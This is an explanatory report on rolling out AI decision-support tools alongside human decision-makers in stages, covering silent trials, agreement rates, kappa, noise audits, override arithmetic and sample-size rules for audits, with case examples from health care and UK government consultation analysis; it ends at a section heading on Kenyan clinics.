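# Phasing in AI Decision-Support Tools Alongside Human Decision-Makers: Stages, Measured Agreement and Overrides

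## Advisory AI, human authority and the stages of a rollout

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use them to flag abnormal scans, judges receive risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, police officers get danger ratings for victims of domestic violence, and banks score loan applicants. Some are short point scales that a clerk could work out by hand, and others are neural networks or large language models. Many organisations introduce a tool in stages. It first runs on real cases with its output hidden, then some staff see the output, and later everyone who makes the decision sees it, but a person still has the final say.

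During these steps a project team can easily measure the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the tool and the staff reach the same answer. The rate is much harder to interpret. A doctor and a tool that agree on 95% of patients may both be right about nearly all of them. They may also be making the same mistakes, or the doctor may have stopped assessing patients independently and started copying the tool's answers. The interpretation depends heavily on when the team measured agreement, because staff cannot copy the tool's answers before they can see them.

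A system that decides alone acts without waiting for a person's approval, as when a bank's software rejects a loan application. The boundary between advising and deciding is sometimes less clear than a product's label suggests. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, describe a system in England's National Health Service (NHS) with two intended uses. As decision support, it marks suspicious areas on the image for a clinician to consider. As a triage tool, it moves some X-rays up the queue. A member of the reporting staff still reads every image, so people still make the diagnosis, but the software decides which patients wait longer.

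### What "the final say" can mean

Organisations that promise to keep a human in charge can mean different things by it. In the most demanding arrangement, which also takes the most time, the person records an answer before seeing the tool's output and may then revise it. This leaves two human answers for every case, so an auditor can see in which cases the tool changed someone's mind and, once the outcome is known, whether the change was for the better. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), recommends training clinicians to make this kind of independent first assessment and to practise on cases where the AI is deliberately wrong.

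A weaker arrangement only requires the person to acknowledge an alert. The alert interrupts their work, and they have to close it, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. The log records that the alert appeared and that somebody dismissed it, but not whether they read it.

In other systems, a person must approve each output before anything happens. Apolitical's *Makerere AI Health Lab* describes a small case from Uganda, where a smartphone fixed to a microscope looks for malaria in blood samples and a technician reviews and confirms each result. This gives the technician full formal control, but how much real control they have depends on the time and information available for each case. Someone who has to approve two hundred outputs in a morning is in effect approving them in bulk.

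In the loosest arrangement, the tool's output takes effect at once and a person later audits a sample. The auditor can have the tool corrected or withdrawn, but the audit comes too late for a case already decided unless someone can still undo the consequence.

In all of these arrangements, the person may depart from the tool's output. An override happens when someone who has seen the output decides differently. A nurse who reaches a different answer while the output is hidden has disagreed with the tool but not overridden it. Counting both cases together would confuse independent disagreement with rejection of advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), a review of legal and governance questions, calls for explicit rules on overrides and for records that let someone reconstruct the decision later: the software version, the relevant input and output, and how the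 clinician interpreted the output when it materially affected care. Some of this is a legal duty, which a later section discusses.

### Why visible advice changes the measurement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) separates errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contradictory information, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the tool did not prompt them. Omissions are harder to find in a log because a case without an alert usually leaves no entry.

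An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), suggests how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was a simulation, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so these percentages are not estimates of how radiologists would perform in a working clinic. The experiment does show that competent radiologists can still follow a bad suggestion.

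Other groups accept AI advice too readily. In a pilot study with mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting those less on average. The same paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI and mostly on themselves. A wider review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of 57 studies, and also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or abruptly lost trust after seeing the AI err. An organisation therefore cannot assume in advance whether its own staff will rely on the AI too much or too little, and has to show them the output and observe how they respond.

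### The sequence and its gates

Published rollout plans follow similar stages, though no standard list exists. A team tests the tool on past cases, runs it on live cases without showing users its output, shows the output to a few users, extends access in a randomised or staggered way, and then puts the tool into general use with monitoring. Some organisations then reduce human review.

A stage gate is a condition, set in advance, that a deployment must meet before moving to its next stage. *Equity-centred, nurse-led implementation of artificial intelligence in community maternal and child health* (2026) proposes a plan for low-resource settings in which nurses do not see the tool until a team has validated or recalibrated it on locally representative data and agreed consent rules with the community. Preset conditions can also halt a deployment. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*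 (2026), on AI in reproductive medicine, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or performance leaves predefined limits.

Setting the condition beforehand matters because people tend to judge results more leniently once they have invested money and effort. A team that hoped for 95% agreement and got 88% can usually find reasons why 88% is good enough. Teams may also read too much into a gate the tool has passed. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (2026), a proposal for connecting AI to hospital records, states that technical success at an early stage justifies neither expansion nor a claim of clinical benefit.

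### Past cases

Developers begin with records whose outcomes they already know. They can run thousands of these cases through the tool in an afternoon, at no risk to anyone, and check whether it separates sick patients from healthy ones, or borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid, in that set of records. If it can't, they have little reason to continue.

A tool that does well on past records may do worse on live cases, partly because the records come from a selected group. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap electrical trace. Only an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan, confirms the disease, so the developers know the correct answer only for patients whose doctors also ordered the scan. A hospital that wants to catch missed disease would run the tool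 on everyone with a trace. The disease is not equally common in the two groups, so the share of the tool's positive results that are correct may also differ.

Past decisions are also a poor target for an AI tool to match. A lending tool that matches 97% of a bank's old decisions has also learned to repeat the bank's mistakes.

### Silent mode

In silent mode the tool processes real cases as they arrive, but the decision-makers cannot see its output. Other names for this include silent trial, shadow trial and shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). A silent run shows whether the data reach the tool in time, how many alerts it would raise in a day, and whether its performance holds up on local cases. Joshi and colleagues cite a tool for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney blockage, in infants. Its performance fell during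 the silent trial because the patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the data format had all changed.

Silent mode also gives the cleanest comparison between tool and person, since neither can influence the other. The Kenyan clinics discussed later used it, as did a fever-surveillance pilot in four Ugandan districts, which the news outlet iAfrica described in August 2026. The pilot's AI tool interprets photographs of malaria rapid tests, according to Medic (2025), the non-profit whose software the local community health workers use. The tool ran in silent mode for four months while these workers, known as Village Health Teams, made their own assessments. A workshop then found "very high agreement" between the two. The project published no percentage, sample size or case count.

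The design was good, but the result is close to unusable. The pilot also had fewer tests than expected, because test kits ran short and phones and connections failed. Without a case count, nobody outside the project can tell how much this weakened the comparison. Agreement alone cannot establish the tool's accuracy, although iAfrica treats the first phase as having dealt with it. If the health worker and the software misread a faint line on a test strip in the same way, the case counts as agreement. Establishing accuracy requires a reference standard, an independent finding such as a laboratory result against which to judge both. In the second phase, planned for three months, the health workers see the AI's interpretation alongside their own. Agreement may well rise then, but the rise will be informative only if the project publishes the agreement figure from the silent first phase for comparison.

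The NHS chest X-ray system had a silent run for a different purpose, to help choose which findings should move an X-ray up the queue. The system can report 124 kinds of finding, and hospitals must make this choice beforehand. In June and July 2024 it ran unseen on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. Bramley and colleagues compared how often each finding occurred in these X-rays and in 1,282 older ones from patients with confirmed lung cancer. Choosing 18 findings would have flagged 90.8% of the cancers and prioritised 10.8% of the referred X-rays. Choosing 41 would have flagged 97.3% but prioritised 37.9%, leaving each prioritised X-ray with less of an advantage in the queue. A clinical group settled on 32 findings, which would have flagged 95.9% of the cancers and prioritised 21.6% of the referred X-rays.

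These numbers are useful for configuring a queue but are weaker evidence of accuracy. Two months was too short to find out which patients had cancer, so the team assumed that 1% did and modelled the rest. On that assumption, 99.95% of the X-rays left in the ordinary queue would be free of detectable cancer, but the figure would be 99% even if the tool prioritised nothing. The team also chose the 32 findings and measured their performance on the same data, which it acknowledges is calibration, not independent validation. The paper's authors include staff of the tool's maker and of the company whose platform ran it.

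The set of older X-rays left out cancers where the original report had described no abnormality. The 95.9% is therefore how often the tool flagged something on images where a human reader already had. This is closer to a measure of agreement with radiologists, on patients who did turn out to have cancer, than to a test of whether the tool catches what they miss. The study gives no rate of agreement with readers across the ordinary referrals.

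Even an unhurried silent run can have problems with its reference standard. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) counted an infant's kidney as obstructed if the child later had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and the guidelines at the time.

A scoping review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, found wide variation in how teams run silent trials and what they measure. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some teams relied on measures with no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no detail on how the model performed in a clinical setting. The review found no formal guidance on how to conduct such a trial. Melissa McCradden, a co-author, leads the CANAIRI project, which is writing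 some, and would like silent trials to become mandatory. For now, a team that reports a silent trial may have made a careful comparison or only checked that the software runs.

Even a careful silent trial cannot show how people will react to the tool's output. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), such a trial supports conclusions about how the tool behaves locally in real time, but cannot establish the full effects of clinicians and AI working together in routine care.

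### Visible use by a few

Once a small group of staff sees the tool's output, a team can learn whether they understand it, how long they take to use it, and when and why they override it. If the team kept the agreement figures from silent mode, it can also estimate how much the tool influences decisions. Suppose agreement on similar cases was 80% in silent mode and is 92% now. Staff moved towards the tool's answer in about 12 of every hundred cases, probably because they saw its output. The team can use the reference standard to check whether those changes were corrections or new mistakes.

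DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers early live studies of AI decision-support tools. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Authors should describe the patients and the users, the users' training, how the output was presented to them, and who made the final decision and how. One item covers how often users agreed with the tool, instances where they departed from its recommendation and why, and cases where they changed their minds because of it. Other items cover errors, harm, usability and changes to the software during the study. Following the guideline does not certify that a tool is safe or a study sound, because it covers only what authors report.

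Authors have often left such things out. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI checklist. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. Many of them came out before the guideline, so the scores are better evidence of earlier reporting habits than of the guideline's effect.

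A small live study is rarely large enough to show that outcomes improved. Its users may also not represent later users. Volunteers probably like the tool more than their colleagues will, and the study's users may have developers nearby to answer questions.

### Randomised and staggered rollout

To find out whether a tool has improved decisions, an organisation needs to know what would have happened without it. Joshi and colleagues argue that an AI tool is an intervention, like a drug. It affects patients through the decisions it changes, and accuracy scores do not measure that causal effect. The most direct method is to randomly assign patients, staff or sites to groups with and without the tool and compare the results.

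A staggered rollout introduces the tool at different sites or to different staff at different times. For example, twelve districts might join in four waves of three, in an order drawn by lot. Until the last wave joins, the districts still without the tool serve as a comparison for those that have it. This suits organisations that intend to give everyone the tool eventually but could not do so all at once. The order has to be random, or at least unrelated to how well a site is doing. If the keenest hospitals go first, the effect of their keenness is hard to separate from the effect of the tool. The analysis must also account for changes over time, since a bad flu season or a new treatment guideline can arrive between waves.

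A good trial of this kind provides the strongest evidence in the sequence, but only about one version of the tool, used in particular places by people with a particular level of training. A group can also do worse even when the tool helps on average.

### General use with monitoring

After the last site joins the rollout, there is no comparison group. Monitoring can still detect problems such as a rise in overrides, a surge in alerts, or false positives from a new scanner. In one study that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, the tool's predicted risks drifted away from the true frequencies while its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable, so a team monitoring only the ranking score would have missed the problem.

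An effective tool can also appear to be failing. If a tool warns that patients are about to deteriorate and nurses respond in time, the patients recover and the records show many warnings that seem false. Another of the reviewed studies showed that this feedback can make a working model seem to get worse, and that retraining it on those records may do harm. Agreement is also hard to interpret in general use, because staff no longer produce an unaided answer. Unless the organisation keeps hiding the tool's output on some cases, a steady 96% agreement could mean that the advice is sound or that tired staff are accepting it without checking.

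El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies that met their criteria for evaluation after development, and few of those directly monitored live use. None was a prospective trial, so there is little evidence about which kind of monitoring protects patients.

### Reduced review

Some organisations eventually let people check fewer outputs, perhaps a random sample or only the cases the tool marks as uncertain. They tend to justify this with the agreement rate from the previous stage, such as physicians approving 99% of outputs. But physicians who skim the outputs could also approve 99%, so the rate supports less review only if someone has checked the approved cases against an independent finding or inserted known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

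Reduced review can show how much staff time the organisation saves and how often the checked cases contain errors, but it reveals little about rare errors in the unchecked cases. As a rule of thumb, when an audit of *n* randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A clean audit of 300 cases is therefore consistent with a 1% error rate, which would mean errors in 500 people's cases a year for a tool that handles 50,000 cases annually. If reviewers see only the cases the tool marks as uncertain, they can't make even this estimate, because they never see the tool's confident mistakes.

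## How agreement and consistency are measured

An audit can count errors only if someone knows the right answers. During much of a rollout nobody does, because patients have not come back yet or loans have not fallen due. Teams therefore measure consistency, the degree to which similar cases get similar answers.

A project can compare the tool's answers with a person's on the same cases. It can also compare the answers of two people who judge the same cases without conferring, and the answers that one person, or the tool, gives to the same case some weeks apart. Many projects report only agreement between the tool and the staff, but that figure is hard to interpret on its own because inconsistency among the staff limits how high it can go.

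Suppose a nurse judges yes-or-no cases and randomly departs from their usual answer in one out of ten. If the nurse sees every case twice, the two answers match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 when both are the usual answer, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when neither is). A tool that always gave the nurse's usual answer would agree with the nurse on 90% of cases. Better software could not raise that figure, because the remaining disagreement comes from the nurse's own inconsistency.

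### Noise and noise audits

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this scatter "noise". Their 2021 book of that name defines it as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be the same. Bias is the average of people's errors, and noise is how much the errors vary. For numerical judgments, such as a prison term or an insurance premium, the two combine as follows:

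mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book to cancer radiotherapy and set out how it divides the noise in a whole organisation:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is a steady difference between people, as when one oncologist always outlines a larger area to irradiate than a colleague. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases, such as one type of tumour. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which has temporary causes like tiredness or time pressure.

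Suppose two judges sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster. Judge A gives the burglar 2 years and the fraudster 6, while Judge B gives the burglar 6 and the fraudster 4. Judge A's average is 4 years and Judge B's is 5, so each is half a year from the overall average, and level noise squared is 0.25. Each judge is 2 years from the two judges' average for the burglar and 1 year from their average for the fraudster, so system noise squared is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. The remaining 2.25 is pattern noise squared. Someone who compared only the judges' overall averages would see a one-year gap but miss the pattern noise, which makes up nine tenths of system noise squared. According to a review on Econlib, the book argues that pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many real systems too.

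A noise audit measures system noise, which is how far people who do the same job differ when they judge the same case. The organisation writes a realistic case and asks several of these people for a precise answer, such as a price in dollars. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that nobody needs to know the correct answer, because if the judgments vary then the errors vary too. Executives at one insurance company expected its underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found about 55%. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives a figure of 43% for the same insurer's claims adjusters. In another audit, which Sibony describes in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, analysts at an investment firm valued the same company from the same accounts, and any two of them differed by 44% on average.

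People may answer an invented case carelessly, which would make them seem less consistent than they are at work. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided this problem by using Poland's judicial exam, in which several hundred candidates, whose careers depend on the result, spend six hours sentencing the same offender from a detailed file. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. With those shares, two candidates picked at random would choose the same type of sentence about 39% of the time. A sentencing tool that recommended a suspended sentence in this case would agree with 54% of the candidates, and any other recommendation would agree with fewer. Sitting judges might differ less than exam candidates, but the exam results do not show whether they do.

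The answers in a noise audit have to be independent. Kahneman says in the McKinsey interview that case conferences would be ideal for discovering noise, except that one person usually prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view. Silent mode similarly keeps staff decisions independent of the tool's, so that the two can be compared.

An audit of this kind cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. If all the underwriters charge 30% too little, the audit finds no noise. A tool that always gives the same wrong answer is also perfectly consistent.

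### The agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate can be high simply because one decision is much more common than the other. If a doctor flags 10% of patients, a tool that never flags anyone agrees with the doctor on 90% of them.

Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their usual rate of flagging but paid no attention to the patient:

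kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance agreement, so kappa is the share of that improvement the raters achieved. For the tool that never flags anyone, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

Here are two pairs of raters, each with 90% agreement over 100 cases.

| | Each flags 10 cases | Each flags 50 cases |
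|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5 | 45 |
| Only the tool flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the person flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Suppose the tool and the person agree on 90 of 100 cases. If each flags 10 cases, the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 (both flag) plus 0.9 × 0.9 (neither flags), or 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each flags 50, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. Kappa is lower in the first case because the tool flags only half of the patients the person flags, compared with nine tenths in the second.

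Kappa depends on how common the condition is as well as on the raters' skill. If a tool and a doctor each independently get a random 5% of patients wrong, they agree on 90.5% of patients however common the condition is. But their kappa is 0.81 in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, and 0.45 in a screening programme where 5% are ill. Kappa is therefore a poor way to compare skill between the two settings. The lower kappa does reflect a real difference, because in the screening programme the tool flags only half of the patients the doctor flags.

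Verbal labels for kappa are of limited help because they differ between scales. One common scale calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", while a stricter one by McHugh calls 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate". The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) cites both scales. It also argues that kappa assumes raters guess at random when unsure, which professionals rarely do, and it follows McHugh in recommending that teams report the raw agreement rate alongside kappa. Publishing the four counts would be better, since readers could calculate both measures from them and see which kind of disagreement is more common.

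### Other experts as the benchmark

People who do the same job disagree, so 100% is usually the wrong target for a tool's agreement with them. A better benchmark is how often two experts agree on the same cases. If two radiologists agree on 85% of scans, a tool that agrees with each of them on 85% does so about as often as another radiologist would. If it agreed with one of them on 97%, the most likely explanations would be that this radiologist saw the tool's output before judging the scans or that the developers trained the tool on this radiologist's reports.

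A tool's agreement with people can be compared with people's agreement with each other only if both are measured the same way, which is not always the case in published comparisons. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes a test of Consult, a tool that sorts public comments into themes. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The first figure counts a match with either group, so Consult had two chances to match while each group had only one.

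If agreement means giving the same answer, a fairer figure can be calculated from these numbers. The two groups differed in 45% of cases, and in those cases Consult could match at most one of them. Since it matched at least one group in 83% of cases, it must have matched both in at least 38%. Its average agreement with each group was therefore between about 60% and 69%. This is still higher than the groups' 55% agreement with each other, but by a much smaller margin than the announcement suggests.

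A larger test had a similar result. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, and Consult's choice of themes agreed with the reviewers' choices more than the reviewers agreed with each other. The evaluation also counts responses where the reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged, so the reviewers evidently saw its answers. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than a comparison in which reviewers chose themes without seeing Consult's.

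Even a fair comparison with experts shows only that the tool agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. Disagreement among experts also limits any study that uses their ratings as its reference standard, including the Kenyan trial in the next section.

### A language model's consistency with itself

A points scale gives the same score whenever someone enters the same facts. Language models are less consistent because they usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs on the same text can differ. Even with the randomness switched off, trivial changes to the text can alter the answer. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested this second effect by measuring how often informal fillers and other surface noise changed language models' verdicts. In realistic amounts, fillers changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts. For a GPT model, each type of noise changed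 about 2%. A team therefore has to measure consistency on the model it uses, and again after an upgrade.

People can agree with each other less often than a model repeats its own answers. The Department for Transport describes a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT, set to low randomness, gave 97% of texts the same label when it labelled them again. Pairs of trained annotators agreed on about 79% of texts, and pairs of crowd-workers on about 56%.

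The department runs about 55 public consultations a year, and its own tool, CAT, handles the written answers. The department built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute on Google's Gemini models. The models first propose a list of themes over several passes. Staff then read a random sample of answers and correct the list. Finally, several models separately check each answer for each theme, and CAT assigns a theme only if a majority of them detect it.

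Voting reduces random mistakes, or noise in the terms of the noise equations, but not bias. If three models are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But models from one family probably share many of their mistakes, and a vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters make. The department found that voting improved the assignment of themes, especially their ranking by frequency. It ran the step that proposes themes five times to allow for variation between runs, but published no similar repeat test for the step that assigns them.

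To measure accuracy, the department treated human coding as the correct answer and ran two kinds of test. In the blind test, people and CAT worked separately. In the live pilots, social researchers saw CAT's work and changed whatever they disagreed with.

| Assigning themes to answers | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Answers from the public | 9,098 | 720 |
| Agreement rate | 93% | 98% |
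| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| F₁ | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Recall is the share of human-assigned themes that CAT also assigned, and precision is the share of CAT's themes that people had also assigned. F₁ combines the two and is high only when both are high. In the blind test, CAT assigned most of the themes that people did, but also many that they did not. The 93% agreement rate obscures these extra themes because most answers mention only a few of the possible themes, and CAT and the people easily agree on the absent ones.

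All the scores are higher in the live pilots, which is expected because reviewers start from the tool's answer. A reviewer who is unsure whether a comment counts as a complaint about cost will often leave the tool's label unchanged. The pilots also used different questions, so some of the increase may have come from easier material.

The department also compared researchers with each other, which helps to separate these explanations. On one question, two researchers independently coded 50 answers and reached a kappa of 0.77. CAT's blind coding reached 0.60 with the human coding. On a survey of residents in Kharkiv, two researchers reached 0.75 with each other, while CAT reached 0.92 with a researcher who had reviewed its output. CAT therefore agreed with the human coding less than a second researcher did, except when the person coding had seen its answers. These are only two questions with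 50 answers each, but the pattern fits anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting answer.

On eight other questions, all blind, CAT agreed with trained crowd-workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. Kappa between the workers was 0.34 to 0.54, and kappa between CAT and the workers was 0.02 to 0.05 higher on each question. The department concludes that CAT performs comparably to human experts. The data support this for crowd-workers, but CAT did worse in the only blind comparison with professional researchers on this measure.

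Results on the same eight questions also show how much a noisy human standard can lower a tool's score. CAT's kappa was between 0.37 and 0.56 against individual workers, and between 0.59 and 0.83 against the majority vote of three workers. CAT's answers were the same in both calculations, but the vote had removed some of the individual workers' mistakes.

The department also checked whether CAT was less accurate for some groups. It calculated an F₁ score for each of 3,612 answers to three questions and related the scores to the writer's age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in scores. Scores were about 0.03 higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity writers than for white writers, a small but statistically significant difference. Scores were 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English,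 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* states that the tool was systematically less accurate for some groups, which is the opposite of what the department found.

However, the check was narrower than a consultation. All the writers came from Prolific, an online panel whose members need reasonable English and computer skills, and only 11 were aged 70 or over. The check also did not cover the step in which a tool proposes themes, where it could overlook a concern that only one group raises.

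The department also found a problem for schemes in which people check only the cases a tool marks as uncertain. The team had hoped to use the model's internal probabilities to measure uncertainty. But the probabilities indicated near certainty for every label the team tested, including labels that reviewers judged wrong, so a rule that sent only uncertain cases to a person would have sent hardly any.

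### What an override rate leaves out

Once staff can see a tool's output, its log also records how often they override it. A low override rate does not by itself show that the tool works. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and staff override it 100 times. With only two possible answers, every override either fixes a mistake or creates one, so the final decisions could be right in anywhere from 800 to all 1,000 cases.

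If 40 overrides fix mistakes and 60 create them, the staff finish with 900 + 40 − 60 = 880 correct decisions, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If 70 fix mistakes and 30 create them, the staff finish with 940 correct decisions, and accuracy rises to 94%. In both cases, the override rate is 10% and the agreement rate is 90%.

More generally, let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *r* the override rate and *f* the share of overrides that are right. Then

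final accuracy = *a* + *rf* − *r*(1 − *f*) = *a* + *r*(2*f* − 1)

Overrides help when *f* is above one half and do harm when it is below, regardless of the accuracy or the override rate.

Getting half of all overrides right is a hard standard to meet because this tool is wrong in only one case out of ten. Random overrides would be right a tenth of the time and would lower accuracy to 82%. To avoid lowering accuracy, staff have to pick out the tool's mistakes five times as well as chance would, or fifty times as well if the tool is right 99% of the time. Staff whose overrides improved on an early version of a tool may therefore lower accuracy with a later, more accurate version, even if their habits haven't changed.

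The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary scan, doctors who override a "healthy" output and order a scan do more good than harm as long as more than one in eleven of those patients has cancer. When a decision has more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. Overrides then improve accuracy if they fix more mistakes than they create.

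To find *f*, a team needs to know the right answer in the cases where staff overrode the tool. Sometimes the decision prevents the team from learning it. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, the team can't observe whether the defendant would have returned to court if released.

### When an audit finds nothing wrong

Statisticians call the 3/*n* limit for an audit that finds no errors the "rule of three". If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of audits of that size would find an error.

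Claims about rare harms take many cases to support. Under the rule of three, a team needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a tool fails in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the team finds a single failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases.

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the checker catches every error. If checkers miss half the errors, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The limit applies separately to each group of people. If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, but only 30 of the cases came from patients who speak another language at home, the error rate for those patients could still be about 10%.

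The Department for Transport similarly had to decide how many answers staff should read to be sure that CAT had not overlooked a theme. For one theme in 5% of answers, the rule of three gives 3 / 0.05, or 60 answers. With 15 themes there are more chances to miss one, and in the department's example, the calculator it built from simulated consultations gives a suggested initial sample of 120 answers.

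### Repeated exposure

All these calculations assume that staff respond to a tool the same way on the first day and the hundredth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, July 2026) sets out how to measure the change and defines four effects on outcomes. An invented trial helps illustrate them. In week ten, doctors who have never seen the tool make 80% of decisions correctly. Those who see it for the first time that week get 86% right, those who have used it from the start get 83%, and those who used it for nine weeks and then lost it get 77%.

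| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 86 − 80 = +6 points |
| Habituation | Continued use against first use | 83 − 86 = −3 points |
| Global | Continued use against no use | 83 − 80 = +3 points |
| Skilling | Tool withdrawn after use against no use | 77 − 80 = −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a useful gain of 3 points, but not that repeated use had halved the benefit or that doctors now did worse without the tool than colleagues who had never had it. If the tool instead caused harm at first and improvement later, the paper suggests training staff on realistic cases before they use it for real decisions.

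Wang and Baiocchi also separate people who would have agreed with the tool anyway from people who yield to it. A yielding decision is one that matches the recommendation only because the person saw it. Suppose that access to the output raises agreement from 80% to 92%, as in the earlier example, and accuracy from 85% to 91%. If nobody departs from the tool merely because they have seen it, 12% of decisions are yielding ones. Dividing the 6-point gain in accuracy by those 12 points gives 0.5. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that three quarters of the changed decisions went from wrong to right and a quarter went from right to wrong.

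To estimate all four effects, the paper recommends a "stepped double wedge" trial. An ordinary staggered rollout varies only the time at which people start using a tool, while this design also varies the time at which they stop. It randomly assigns staff to have the tool throughout, never have it, gain it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. Every period after the start therefore includes people in each of the four situations from the example.

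Trials rarely look for these changes. In a review of 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, Wang and Baiocchi found that 51 (18.6%) examined how effects changed with repeated exposure or carried over after people lost access. The percentage may be a little off, because an AI research tool did the searching and screening and one of the two researchers corrected many of its data entries by hand.

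A common alternative shows or hides the output at random for each decision. This mixes up the effects because all staff see the output for only some of their decisions. If they gradually come to follow a fairly accurate tool more often, the trial underestimates the benefit of using it for every case. The trial overestimates that benefit if staff gradually start ignoring the tool because of false alarms.

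The double wedge needs many decision-makers. In the paper's simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect with lower overall error than the per-decision design only when there were more than about 175 decision-makers if past exposure mattered strongly, or more than about 3,700 if it mattered weakly. The median trial in the review had 89. For a small trial that needs only the global effect, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler design that gives each person the tool either always or never. That design cannot isolate habituation or loss of skill.

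The method also assumes that staff do not influence one another and that the tool stays the same throughout. Colleagues on a ward talk about whether a new tool is any good, so a hospital may have to randomise whole sites, which takes even more people. The method does not yet cover language models that write free text and adapt to their users, which the paper leaves to future work.

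## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: silent running, coaching and a randomised trial

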